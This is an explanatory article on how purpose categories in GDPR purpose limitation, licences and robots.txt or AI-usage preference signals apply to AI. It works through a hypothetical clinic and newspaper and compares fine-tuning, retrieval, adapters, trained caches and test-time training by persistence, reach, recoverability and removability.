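# Purpose categories for AI: how rules about permitted uses hold up as the technology changes

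## What are purpose categories, and why do rules rely on them?

Many rules control what others may do with data and published work by naming uses. A clinic may keep a patient's phone number "to arrange appointments". A photographer licenses a picture "for editorial use". A website asks automated visitors not to take its pages "for AI training". Each of these phrases names a purpose category, which is a class of use to which a rule attaches a permission, a ban or a condition.

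The method is much older than modern AI. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the European data protection regulators in the Article 29 Working Party, traces it to a 1973 Council of Europe resolution that told private companies not to use stored personal information for new purposes without authorisation. AI strains the method because one copy of a text can now serve several purposes. After a single visit to a newspaper's website, a company can use the same article to train a model, build a search index and supply facts for a chatbot's answer.

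### A clinic, a contract and a newspaper

A hypothetical clinic in the European Union holds several years of patients' messages, which it collected to arrange appointments. The clinic is subject to the *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and forbids them to process it further in a way incompatible with those purposes. This principle is called purpose limitation. The clinic's purpose category is "arranging appointments", and anything it later does with the messages is judged against that purpose. Patients tend to mention why they need an appointment, so many of the messages also count as health data, which Article 9 protects more strictly.

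The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a related example in *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*. A family doctor gives the practice's patient list to a spouse who runs a travel agency, so that the agency can offer holiday deals to patients who need to recuperate. The ICO treats this as plainly incompatible with the purpose the data was collected for, but few AI uses are as easy to judge.

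Contracts and licences work similarly, except that the parties write the categories themselves. Suppose the clinic rents its booking software under a contract that lets the supplier process the messages "solely to provide the service". The meaning of this use clause depends on what the parties think the service includes. Datasets carry use clauses too. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), which deals with AI models trained on brain recordings, gives the example of contributors who limited their data to "therapeutic research only, no commercial use". It advises developers who merge datasets with different terms to follow the strictest terms for now.

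Websites state their wishes in a file called robots.txt. Take an invented regional newspaper whose editors want readers to find its articles through search engines, but do not want AI companies to train on them. The file sits at the top level of the newspaper's site, where crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) look for it. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, set out the format: a "user-agent" line names a crawler, and the lines below it list the paths that the crawler may or may not fetch. The newspaper's file might read:

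```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

GPTBot is a crawler that OpenAI uses to gather training data. Google-Extended is a label that Google looks for in the file. Sites can use it to keep their content out of the training of future Gemini models without affecting their place in Search. The last group admits every other crawler, including those of search engines. The file uses these names in place of purposes and never mentions training, so the editors have to know which name goes with which use.

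A newer kind of line, such as "Content-Signal: ai-train=no", names the use itself. This format, from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, is a preference signal, a machine-readable statement of which uses a publisher wants or refuses. It applies only to what happens after a crawler fetches the page, not to the fetching itself. Neither method is common among small companies. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined 569 startups' sites and found that 15 blocked at least one training crawler while leaving open all three of the AI search crawlers it checked, which is close to what the newspaper wants. Twenty-six had a Content-Signal line. Startups generally want publicity, so newspapers may well block more.

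These examples name different kinds of things. "Arranging appointments" is an aim, "ai-train" is a technical operation, and "GPTBot" is a particular web crawler. People loosely call all of them purposes, but the differences start to matter once the technology changes.

### Why name uses at all

Under the GDPR, consent makes processing lawful only "for one or more specific purposes". The Article 29 Working Party explained that people who know the purpose can predict what will happen to their data and can object to it. A stated purpose also gives others a standard for measuring an organisation's "mission creep", the gradual spread of uses beyond the original one. The regulators listed phrases that are usually too vague to count as specific: "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research".

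Vague wording is still a problem thirteen years after that warning. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* urges researchers to move beyond "future research" in consent forms and to disclose that they may use the data to train general-purpose models, reuse it in other fields and adapt the models later for purposes nobody can yet foresee. Even a precise form can mislead, and *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a study of online advertising written before the GDPR, warns that cleverly phrased requests for consent can undermine purpose limitation. Longer descriptions don't reliably solve these problems. The Working Party thought that long, legalistic descriptions could be counterproductive when they amount to disclaimers. A form that lists today's techniques one by one also leaves out any that engineers invent later.

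Categories also matter for automated systems, because a crawler that visits millions of sites cannot negotiate with each of them. Crawlers and sites need a short list of shared labels. The AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting such a list. The group's September draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has three labels, for AI training, AI use and search, and a publisher can answer yes or no to each. Software has to ignore any label it does not recognise, so if the newspaper added its own label against summaries, it would have no effect.

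Other proposals offer longer lists. One, a file called ai.txt, covers actions such as clipping, describing, rephrasing, transcribing and translating, according to *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026). A longer list lets a publisher be more exact, but each label works only if the crawler's operator has built support for it.

The newspaper could instead block every crawler, but it would then disappear from search as well. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system for charging AI agents for access, reports that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve mixed uses, so a site that bans training can also lose readers. Publishers who react to commercial AI crawlers often shut out archives and academic researchers too, because an ordinary robots.txt rule cannot distinguish between these uses. Outright bans have a similar drawback for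 personal data. The Working Party accepted that data already gathered may be useful for purposes nobody specified at the start, and thought the law should leave some room for that.

### The technical terms

Most disputes about these categories turn on what happens to data inside an AI system, and a handful of terms cover it.

*Parameters*, also called weights, are the learned numbers inside a model, and they persist from one request to the next. In a simple spam filter, one parameter might set how strongly the word "prize" counts towards classifying an email as spam. *Training* means adjusting those numbers on data. Engineers run thousands of labelled emails through the filter, and a program adjusts the numbers whenever the filter misclassifies one. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. A company might fine-tune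 a general language model on its own customer letters so that new drafts follow the house style.

*Inference* means running a trained model to produce an output from an input, as when a phone's keyboard suggests the next word. Inference does not normally change the model's parameters. *Context* is the text or other data that a model receives for one request. If someone pastes a tenancy agreement into a chatbot and asks about the notice period, the agreement is part of the context. The model does not retain the agreement afterwards, although the company that runs the chatbot may store a copy.

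In *retrieval-augmented answering*, which companies often call grounding, the software searches for relevant documents when a question arrives and places them in the model's context, so that the model answers from them. If a reader asks when the town's swimming pool reopens, the software might fetch this morning's article from the regional newspaper, and the model might take the date from it.

*Agent memory* is information that an AI system stores in one session and reads in later ones. An assistant that books restaurants might save a note that its user is vegetarian and load it a month later. The note is usually stored in a file or database outside the model.

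*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer might collect a large model's translations of a million sentences and train a small model on them, so that the small one can translate offline on a phone. The developer may never have seen the texts the large model was trained on.

These definitions seem to make training easy to separate from everything else, because only training changes the parameters, but the boundary is less clear in real systems.

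### How categories fail

A category can fail in three ways. The first is a *gap*, where a new use falls in no category. According to Rijo's *Explaining Google-Extended* (2026), the Google-Extended label blocks Gemini training and the grounding of answers in Google's Gemini products, but it has no effect on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on Google's results pages, or on AI Mode, Google's conversational search. A newspaper that used Google-Extended to refuse "AI" would still find its reporting in those summaries. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026) reports that Google has since begun testing a separate control for these features.

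The effect of a gap depends on the rule's default for things it does not name. In robots.txt, a crawler that matches no group may fetch everything. The AIPREF draft labels such cases "unknown" and takes no position on what a company should then do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that India's data protection law requires consent for any use outside a closed list of exceptions. If customers' original consent did not cover training, a company that wants to train on their old data must ask again, anonymise the data or not train on it.

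An *overlap* arises when one use falls in two categories. Search engines train their own models, so a search engine that trains on the newspaper's articles is doing both "search" and "training", and the newspaper has allowed the first but refused the second. Keller and Thomson give search priority, provided that the resulting model serves only the search application, which might surprise an editor who ticked "no training". They note that the working group has not yet agreed on the definitions.

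*Drift* means that a label stays the same while the practice under it changes. Web publishers have long used the tags NoArchive and NoCache to keep search engines from showing stored copies of their pages. Microsoft later treated the tags as a refusal of certain AI uses as well. According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), that second meaning ends on 1 March 2027, and sites that rely on it must switch to the new common signal. A site owner who does nothing will have the same tags but less protection. The new signal also covers more than its name suggests. *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026) describes it as a way to block scraping for AI training, but at Google it will also cover Gemini grounding.

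A category may have none of these faults and still be impossible to check from outside. Google-Extended has no crawler of its own. Google collects the pages with its ordinary crawlers and may use a crawled page several times, so the newspaper's server log shows the same visit whether the article ends up in the search index, in a training set or in both. Google states that its standard crawlers always respect sites' choices, but the newspaper cannot confirm or refute this from its log. Robots.txt also offers no way to prove that a visitor calling itself GPTBot belongs to OpenAI. Koster and colleagues write that their rules are "not a form of access authorization".

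The clinic's patients are in a somewhat better position. The GDPR requires an organisation to show that it has kept to its purposes, and the Article 29 Working Party warned regulators not to take a stated purpose on trust, because an organisation may pursue a different one in practice. A regulator can demand records, though a patient mostly sees the privacy notice.

AI companies also face a checking problem, because they cannot always tell whose wish a signal expresses. *Who sets the consent signal* (2026) identifies hosting and shop platforms, including Shoptet and IdoSell, that by default put an AI opt-out in their customers' robots.txt files, which the owners can change. The opt-out looks like the publisher's decision, even though the publisher may never have opened the file.

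### Two organisations, two kinds of trouble

Suppose the clinic's software supplier now offers an assistant that looks up a patient's old messages to find the times that usually suit them, and keeps notes between conversations. The supplier improves the assistant by fine-tuning its model on the receptionists' replies. All of this helps to arrange appointments, so the clinic could argue that its original purpose covers it. The category names an aim, so it stretches easily to new techniques. But the fine-tuning may store some information from the messages in a model that other clinics use, which few patients would have expected when they asked to move an appointment.

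The newspaper has nearly the opposite problem, because its robots.txt file names crawlers and its Content-Signal line names an operation, so each new product may need a new entry. When an assistant answers a reader's question from one of the paper's articles and adds a link, nobody has trained a model on the article, and it is debatable whether the reader was "searching". The editors never decided whether this counts as searching because nobody had asked them. Which ways of naming a use still work when a new technique appears?

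## Where does training end and use begin inside an AI system?

A website that prohibits "training" and a contract that allows processing "solely to provide the service" both assume that people can tell whether a system is learning from a document or only using it, a distinction that looks easy in textbooks.

### The textbook split

Training changes a model's parameters. Let θ stand for all of them together, x for a piece of training text, and L for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts x. One training step is

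```
θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ; x)
```

The gradient ∇L gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training subtracts the gradient, multiplied by the learning rate η, from the parameters to lower the loss. For example, if a toy model outputs its single parameter, θ = 2, and the correct output is 3, the loss could be (θ − 3)². The gradient is then 2(θ − 3) = −2, so with η = 0.1 the parameter moves from 2 to 2 − 0.1 × (−2) = 2.2. A language model is trained the same way, but it has billions of parameters and its loss measures how well it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one).

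Inference leaves θ alone. Given a context c, the model assigns a probability to each possible output, and the software draws one of them:

```
y ~ p(y | c, θ)
```

The next request brings a new context c but uses the same parameters θ. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares storing facts in θ with supplying them in c. The experimenters trained 20 facts into a model one after another, then asked about them without showing the facts, so any benefit had to come from the changed parameters. For comparison, they gave the original model the fact in the prompt along with the question.

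Rule-writers had understandable reasons to adopt this split. Developers usually trained a model, then released it as a file for others to run. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what builds up around such a release, including benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs, all of which refer to one fixed set of parameters. The practical consequences also matched the formulas. A document that had shaped θ could affect every user and was hard to remove, whereas a document in the context affected one answer. A rule-writer who cared about those consequences could probably cover them all with the single word "training".

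Suppose the regional newspaper reports that the town's swimming pool will reopen on 12 May, and a company wants its assistant to give the right date. The company has at least five ways to do this, and the word "training" fits some of them much better than others.

### Fine-tuning on the article

The company can run the training step on the article until the parameters encode the date, but a single text is poor training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested a model with seven billion parameters on questions about short passages without showing it the passages. It answered 32.7% correctly before fine-tuning and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage itself. When they also trained it on implications it had drawn from the passage, it answered 39.7% correctly. A company would therefore probably have a model restate the pool article in several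 ways and train on the restatements too. Much of the training text would then contain none of the newspaper's sentences, although every fact in it came from the newspaper.

In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the newspaper's situation. They collected about 170,000 news documents from June and July 2025, later than anything in the base model's training data, and used another model to help write 10,000 questions about them. The figures below are for the English version and an eight-billion-parameter model.

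| Method | Correct answers | Seconds until the answer starts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model without the news | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Full fine-tuning on the news | 26.9% | 0.39 |
| Retrieval of one document | 33.8% | 1.81 |
| Retrieval with a second model re-sorting the results | 39.5% | 4.05 |
| RING | 35.1% | 0.40 |

Plain retrieval beat fine-tuning by about seven percentage points but took more than four times as long to begin. Xu and colleagues built RING, a system that trains the news into a separate block of parameters and then teaches the model to write out a relevant fragment before it answers. They call this step retrieval, although the model has no index and produces the fragment from its parameters. With a larger model of 14 billion parameters, RING reached 41.2% accuracy and the best retrieval pipeline 38.3%, so a retrieval pipeline is not always more accurate.

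Fine-tuning is also awkward for news, which arrives every day. When Xu and colleagues trained on batches of documents in sequence, the score for full fine-tuning fell from about 27% to about 12% after they had added 100,000 documents. RING stayed above 30%, but it still needs more training whenever the collection changes.

### Retrieval into the context

The company can instead keep a copy of the article in an index and retrieve it whenever a reader asks about the pool, which leaves the model's parameters θ unchanged. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, calls this the default for businesses whose models must answer from documents the vendor did not train on. If the council postpones the reopening, the company only has to replace the copy in the index.

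The drawback is that the model has to process the text again for every question. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, put this at about 1,000 tokens per question for the financial reports in their tests and 11,000 for the patient records, counting only the one relevant document. The other routes are mostly attempts to avoid this repeated processing.

### A low-rank adapter

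An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour and leaves its original parameters untouched. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, works on the large tables of numbers (matrices) that make up a model's layers. If W is one of these matrices, the adapted layer uses

```
W′ = W + BA
```

where B and A are much smaller matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 parameters. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Each contains 32,768 numbers, so the adapter adds 65,536 parameters, or 1/256 of the original count. The training step runs on A and B only.

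Engineers can make one adapter for each document. In *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), a system loads the relevant documents' adapters instead of placing their text in the context, and loading them takes about 1% of the computation needed to produce one token. For the pool question, a search engine would find the newspaper's article, the system would load that article's adapter, and the model would answer without the text in its context.

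It is unclear whether this company has trained its model on the article. In one sense it plainly has, because it ran gradient descent on the article's content. But the original weights, W, are unchanged, so unloading the adapter restores the original model. Defining training as adjusting a model's parameters doesn't settle whether parameters added for one question are part of the model.

Adapters currently store documents less faithfully than a context does. Rakotonirina and colleagues compared several methods on five collections of documents. When they gave the model the right document, it scored 73.6 on average with the text in context, 64.5 with an adapter and 24.9 with neither. The gap widened when the system had to find the documents itself. On questions about IT support, the adapter score fell from 57.4 with one retrieved document to 23.5 with three, because the system had to merge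 separately trained adapters. Three other ways of merging did no better.

Training one adapter on the whole collection worked better, scoring 40.0 with three documents. This gives companies a reason to pool many documents in one adapter, even though nobody can then remove one article's contribution by deleting a file. In the news test by Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning with LoRA on the collection scored 21.4%, lower than full fine-tuning.

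### A trained cache

Most current language models are transformers, which process text using attention. For each token in the prompt, each layer computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers. The key works roughly like a label, and the value like the content filed under it. When the model produces a new token, it compares that token's query with all the stored keys and blends the matching values. Servers cache the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. An ordinary cache is only the context in another form, since the same text and the same θ always give the same cache.

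In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained the cache instead of computing it. They froze every parameter of the model and had it quiz itself about a long document. They adjusted a much smaller set of keys and values until the model's answers resembled those it gave with the document in context. Across their benchmarks, this "cartridge" produced answers as good as those with the full text, using 38.6 times less memory. Making one for an eight-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors. A server loads the finished cartridge the same way it loads a saved prompt.

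The company could truthfully say that it had changed none of the model's parameters, even though it had run a training job on the newspaper's article. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cartridge simply to predict a document's next token, it memorised the document almost perfectly but handled other kinds of question badly. A company could therefore hold a near-complete copy of an article in a file that contains no readable text.

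Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) compared cartridges with plain retrieval in *Cartridges at Scale*. They made one cartridge for each document and used an ordinary search engine to choose which to load. One of their collections consisted of fictional patient records, a rough stand-in for the hypothetical clinic. On those records, cartridges and retrieved text both answered 75.4% of the questions correctly, but the cartridges took up 2,673 tokens of the model's input and the text 9,860. On stories and magazine-style articles, cartridges scored 75.3% against 73.9% for retrieved text, with about half the tokens. Retrieved text did better on IT support questions, by 73.2% to 71.0%, probably because those answers depend on exact wording, and it also did better on financial reports full of tables.

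These savings require a lot of computation upfront. Hardalov and colleagues generated 100 to 200 questions per document and then trained on the answers, often for 10 to 20 passes. The compressed record also takes more storage than the text. For an eight-billion-parameter model, a 12,000-token record compressed twentyfold needs about 85 MiB, while the text would fit in well under 1 MiB.

Their experiments also bear on deletion. They trained the cartridges for 20 patients together, so information about one patient might have leaked into another's cartridge. But when they left out the cartridge that a question depended on, accuracy dropped to between 27% and 31%, below the 37.5% the model scored with no records. This suggests that deleting a cartridge removes most of what the model could use. Hardalov and colleagues say it is unclear how much a determined person could extract from a cartridge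 that still exists.

### Parameters that change on the spot

Some systems run the training step while they process a user's text. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that treats its prompt as training data. It predicts each token of the prompt from the tokens before it and adjusts its weights W according to the error:

```
W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ_t(W_(t−1))
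```

Apart from the notation, this is the textbook formula for training. The version tested makes one update per 1,000 tokens and changes only part of the last quarter of its layers. With 128,000 tokens of context, it ran 2.7 times faster than a standard transformer of the same size and predicted the next token slightly better. It was much worse at exact recall, finding a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens of text 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard transformer.

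The system starts each new text from the same initial weights. If a reader pastes in the pool article, the update helps that reader and is then discarded. A literal ban on training would still forbid this system from processing the article, but would allow a standard transformer to process it to answer the same reader's question.

An update can also be permanent. In the system built by Zweiger and colleagues, the model reads a passage, writes its own training notes, and fine-tunes itself on them. After they rewarded the model for writing useful notes, it scored 47.0% on unseen passages, compared with 39.7% for notes written without that practice. Each round of updating and testing took 30 to 45 seconds, and the model gradually got worse on earlier passages as it trained on new ones. For the newspaper, this amounts to fine-tuning, except that no engineer prepared the data.

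By contrast, document-to-adapter methods produce new parameters without training on the document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) first trained a separate network on many other texts. Given the pool article, this network reads it once and outputs the matrices A and B in under a second. It computes no loss on the article and takes no gradient step, so by the textbook definition the operation is inference, even though its output is parameters. On short passages, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in context. Training an adapter on the passage in the usual way took more than 100 seconds and gave worse results. A 128,000-token document required more than 12 GB of extra memory in context, but less than 50 MB as an adapter.

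According to *vSFT* (2026), other researchers have since extended these methods to code repositories and to the skills of AI agents. A company can also store the text and generate the adapter only when a request needs it, which makes the method close to retrieval. A document's contents can also be partly recovered from its adapter. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), researchers loaded an adapter, left the document out of the prompt, and questioned the model to find out what the document had contained. The accuracy of the recovered content depends on the network that made the adapter.

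### When reading a prompt resembles training

Theoretical work also blurs the boundary between training and use. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) shows that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, the usual method of training, on examples in its prompt without changing the model's parameters.

A small case shows how. Suppose the prompt gives two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks what 3 maps to. One way to answer is to fit a rule y = wx by training. Start at w = 0 and use half the sum of the squared errors as the loss. The gradient is then −(1×2 + 2×4) = −10, so one step with η = 0.1 gives w = 1 and the prediction 3. (More steps would approach the right answer, 6.)

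A simplified attention layer can give the same prediction as the training step. Its keys are the inputs 1 and 2, its values are the outputs times η, 0.2 and 0.4, and its query is 3. It multiplies the query by each key, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these to weight the values: 3×0.2 + 6×0.4 = 3. Further layers can take further training steps. Von Oswald and colleagues also found strong evidence that transformers learn this solution on their own when researchers train them on simple regression tasks, which involve fitting a formula to examples.

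Later papers revised the details. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) argues for a variant of gradient descent that rescales each step to suit the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) rejects gradient descent in favour of a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Most of this evidence comes from regression problems, and it is much less clear what happens when a large model answers a question about a news story.

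Even if the resemblance were exact, a rule-writer would have no reason to treat prompts as training. The w in the example exists only during one request, as numbers passing through the layers. Other users get nothing from it, and it is gone once the server clears the prompt. If a rule counted every computation equivalent to gradient descent as training, it could apply to any chatbot whose prompt includes a few examples, and a newspaper that refused training would have refused ordinary use as well. A rule-writer wouldn't find a better place to draw the line in the mathematics, either. Tandon and colleagues point out that standard attention is itself a special case of one family of test-time training methods, so engineers can move gradually from one to the other.

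### Four properties that still differ

Fine-tuning and test-time training use the same formula to update a model's weights, but fine-tuning on an article can change the answers every user gets, while a test-time update is lost when the session ends. The textbook distinction counts making an adapter as training and retrieving a passage as use, but a company that makes a separate adapter for each article can withdraw either one by deleting its stored copies.

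The table compares the routes by how long the effect lasts, whom it reaches, whether someone can recover the source, and whether the company can remove it. The newspaper may want an answer to lead back to its article, but a patient of the clinic would usually prefer that nobody could recover anything. Xu and colleagues warn that a model which writes fragments from its parameters may paraphrase or distort them, which makes credit harder to trace. The fifth route has two rows because its two forms behave differently. The table leaves out copies that the company keeps for other reasons, such as conversation logs that it might train on later or notes in an agent's memory.

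| Route for the article | How long the effect lasts | Which other users it reaches | Can someone recover the source? | Can the company remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Until the company replaces the model, though later training may weaken it | Everyone who uses that model | In part, often reworded or distorted | With difficulty; the sure way is to return to an earlier version or retrain without the article |
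| Retrieval into the context | One request, though the indexed copy stays | Anyone whose question brings up the article | Yes, word for word | Yes, by deleting the indexed copy |
| Low-rank adapter | As long as the company keeps and loads it | Anyone whose request loads the adapter | In part | Easily if the adapter covers one article; otherwise the company must retrain the adapter |
| Trained cache | As long as the company keeps and loads it | Anyone whose request loads the cache | Sometimes almost word for word, depending on the training | Mostly, by deleting the cache, if each article has its own |
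| Test-time update | Until the session ends, unless the system saves the new weights | Nobody, unless the system saves the new weights | Poorly from the weights alone | Yes, by discarding the updated weights |
| Document turned into an adapter | As long as the company keeps the adapter or the text it came from | Anyone whose request loads the adapter | In part, by questioning the adapted model | Yes, by deleting both the adapter and the stored text |

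## How does data protection law decide whether a new AI use fits an old purpose?

Under the GDPR, when the clinic wants to do something new with its patients' messages, its lawyers compare why it collected them with why it wants to use them now. The GDPR has no categories for retrieval, adapters or fine-tuning, and the technique matters mainly through its effects on patients. The law therefore usually covers new techniques, but two careful lawyers can apply it to the same facts and disagree.

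### The five factors

Article 5(1)(b) states purpose limitation as a double negative, as the Article 29 Working Party pointed out in its 2013 opinion. Legislators prohibited incompatible later uses rather than requiring every later use to be compatible, which gives organisations some flexibility. The Working Party also read "further processed" broadly, to cover everything after collection, even storage.

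The EU was still drafting the GDPR at the time, and one draft of its Article 6(4) would have let organisations escape the prohibition by finding a new legal ground for the new use. The Working Party asked legislators to drop that clause and adopt a list of factors, and they largely did. Under the final Article 6(4), an organisation that wants to reuse data must consider, among other things:

1. any link between the original purpose and the new one;
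2. the context of collection, especially the relationship between the organisation and the people concerned;
3. the nature of the data, especially whether it includes sensitive kinds such as health data;
4. the possible consequences for those people;
5. safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

The article does not weight the factors or set a threshold for passing. The Working Party thought that strength on one factor could make up for weakness on another, so good safeguards might compensate for a change of purpose. It expected the importance of each factor to shift as technology and business practice changed. It also warned against comparing only the wording of the old and new purposes, because companies would then write their purposes in ever more legalistic terms to keep their options open.

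The opinion illustrates the range with a shop that delivers organic vegetable boxes. Using a customer's address every week for delivery needs no analysis. If the shop wants to email her offers for its dairy products, or pass her details to a new organic butcher nearby, it has to work through the factors, and it may reach a different answer for each plan. If it secretly gives bigger discounts to customers with Windows computers than to those with Apple ones, a reasonable customer would object, and the use is very probably incompatible.

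Article 6(4) lets an organisation skip the assessment when the people concerned consent to the new use, or when the use rests on a law that protects certain public objectives, such as national security.

### How specific the old purpose must be

The comparison only works if the original purpose is clear enough. The Working Party required organisations to fix their purposes no later than collection, in enough detail to show which processing they cover and which they don't. Sweden's regulator, IMY, still gives several of the phrases that the Working Party called too vague as examples of vague purposes. It adds that an employer that logs its staff's activity cannot give "checks" as the purpose without saying what the checks are for.

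An organisation may group related operations under one overall purpose, such as sending reminders and rebooking cancelled slots under "arranging appointments". But the regulators warned against naming one broad purpose to justify activities only remotely related to it.

If the clinic's privacy notice had instead said "running and improving our services", the clinic would probably have gained little, even though that wording covers almost anything its software supplier might invent. The Working Party held that a vague or misleading notice does not free an organisation to do as it likes. A regulator would work out the real purpose from the facts, including what patients could reasonably have understood when they wrote in.

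### Compatibility and legal basis

Besides a purpose, an organisation needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Article 6(1) recognises six, including consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation and the organisation's legitimate interests. Legiscope (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, describes the purpose as what the organisation is trying to achieve and the legal basis as the condition in the law that permits the processing.

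AI developers mostly rely on the legal ground of legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party and brings together the national regulators, sets out three conditions for this ground in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted for public consultation on 7 July. The organisation must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the data for that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the organisation's interest. Lawyers call the last condition the balancing test.

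The EDPB distinguishes a purpose from the related interest, which is the broader benefit the organisation hopes to gain. The clinic's supplier has an interest in selling better booking software, and its purpose might be to train a model that drafts replies to patients. That purpose can be incompatible with the reason patients wrote to the clinic even if the interest is respectable.

According to the Working Party, an organisation must meet both requirements, and a new legal basis alone does not make an incompatible use lawful. Whether a compatible use needs a new basis is less settled. Recital 50, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, states that a compatible use needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the collection. Some lawyers accept this as written, while others give more weight to the Working Party's 2013 view and would have the clinic identify a basis for each new use. The disagreement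 matters less for the clinic than for most organisations, because Article 9 prohibits processing the health data in its messages unless one of the article's own exceptions applies.

### The clinic's messages

Suppose the clinic's supplier proposes three features. The first would search a patient's old messages when she writes again. The second would index everyone's messages so that staff can ask an assistant questions about them. For the third, the supplier would fine-tune a model on the messages and the receptionists' replies, then offer that model to other clinics.

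| Factor | Search to answer the same patient | Index for a staff assistant | Fine-tune a model for other clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link with arranging appointments | Same purpose | Close for scheduling questions, weak for others | Weak, since it mostly helps the supplier and its other customers |
| Context | She wrote to the clinic and expects it to remember | Patients expect receptionists to read messages, but perhaps not every employee | Patients confided in a clinic, and few have heard of the supplier |
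| Nature of the data | Her own health details | Every patient's health details, searchable in one place | Many patients' health details in a training set |
| Consequences | Small, such as an awkward reply | Depends on the questions staff ask | Hard to reverse, and details may surface elsewhere |
| Possible safeguards | Fetch only her messages about scheduling | Limit access by role, log questions, leave out clinical details | Remove identities, train on invented examples, ask patients first |
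| Likely result | Compatible | Compatible for scheduling, disputed beyond it | Incompatible without consent, unless the data is truly anonymous |

Searching a patient's old messages to schedule her own appointment is the easy case. If they show that she can only come after four o'clock, the software can offer her half past four on Thursday, as a receptionist would. A strict lawyer could still object that the Working Party reserved its easy category for processing done in a way "customary" for the purpose. A language model at a clinic's reception desk was not customary in 2013, and whether it is now depends on the clinic. The clinic can easily address this objection by telling patients about the software. The bigger risk is that the search also brings up an old message about depression that is irrelevant to scheduling, but that would mainly breach data minimisation, the rule that organisations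 may process only the data they need.

The staff assistant uses the same technique, retrieval into the context, but the legal answer can change with the question. A receptionist who asks which patients prefer mornings is arranging appointments. A manager who asks which patients have mentioned back pain, in order to promote the clinic's new physiotherapy service, is using health data for marketing. A question such as "Who cancels most often?" is harder to classify. One lawyer would call it part of running an appointment book. Another would point out that the clinic might give frequent cancellers worse slots, and that some of them cancel because they are ill. The Working Party included exclusion and discrimination among the consequences to consider, along with the distress people feel when they lose control over personal information. The clinic's best argument is the design of its software.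 If the assistant can open only the record of the patient the receptionist is serving, it cannot answer most of the disputed questions.

For the shared model, much depends on whose purpose the training serves. The supplier normally processes the messages on the clinic's instructions. Once it decides to train a product for itself, the GDPR treats it as a controller, the organisation legally responsible for that use. The Working Party regarded processing by a different controller in another context, with unknown consequences, as a warning sign. It also held that the status of the person who collected the data, such as a physician, can raise expectations of confidentiality. It left less room for reuse the more sensitive the data, but did not rule out reusing even highly sensitive data.

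The supplier could reasonably reply that most receptionists' messages are formulaic ("We have moved your appointment to Tuesday"), that the model would learn a style of writing, and that this clinic's patients would also benefit from better software. That reply is weaker if the training set contains "We have moved your chemotherapy to Tuesday" next to a name. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, adopted in December 2024, regulators should treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting that data out of it, whether by deliberate extraction or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. A developer that cannot show this still holds personal data after deleting the training set. The EDPB acknowledges in its July draft that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

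The supplier could instead train an adapter on the same messages and load it only for this clinic. The link with the original purpose would be much closer, the patients' details would not reach other clinics, and the clinic could delete the adapter. By these factors, training the adapter is easier to defend than using the index for marketing, although a rule against "training" would forbid the adapter and allow the marketing.

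### Stating a purpose for a general-purpose model

A company that builds a general language model may not know who will use it or what for, so it has no obvious purpose to state that is as specific as "arranging appointments". Regulators have responded by accepting a description of the model in place of its eventual use. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB acknowledged that a developer may not yet know the context of deployment, but it still expected some detail, such as the type of model, its expected functions and whatever the developer already knows about that context.

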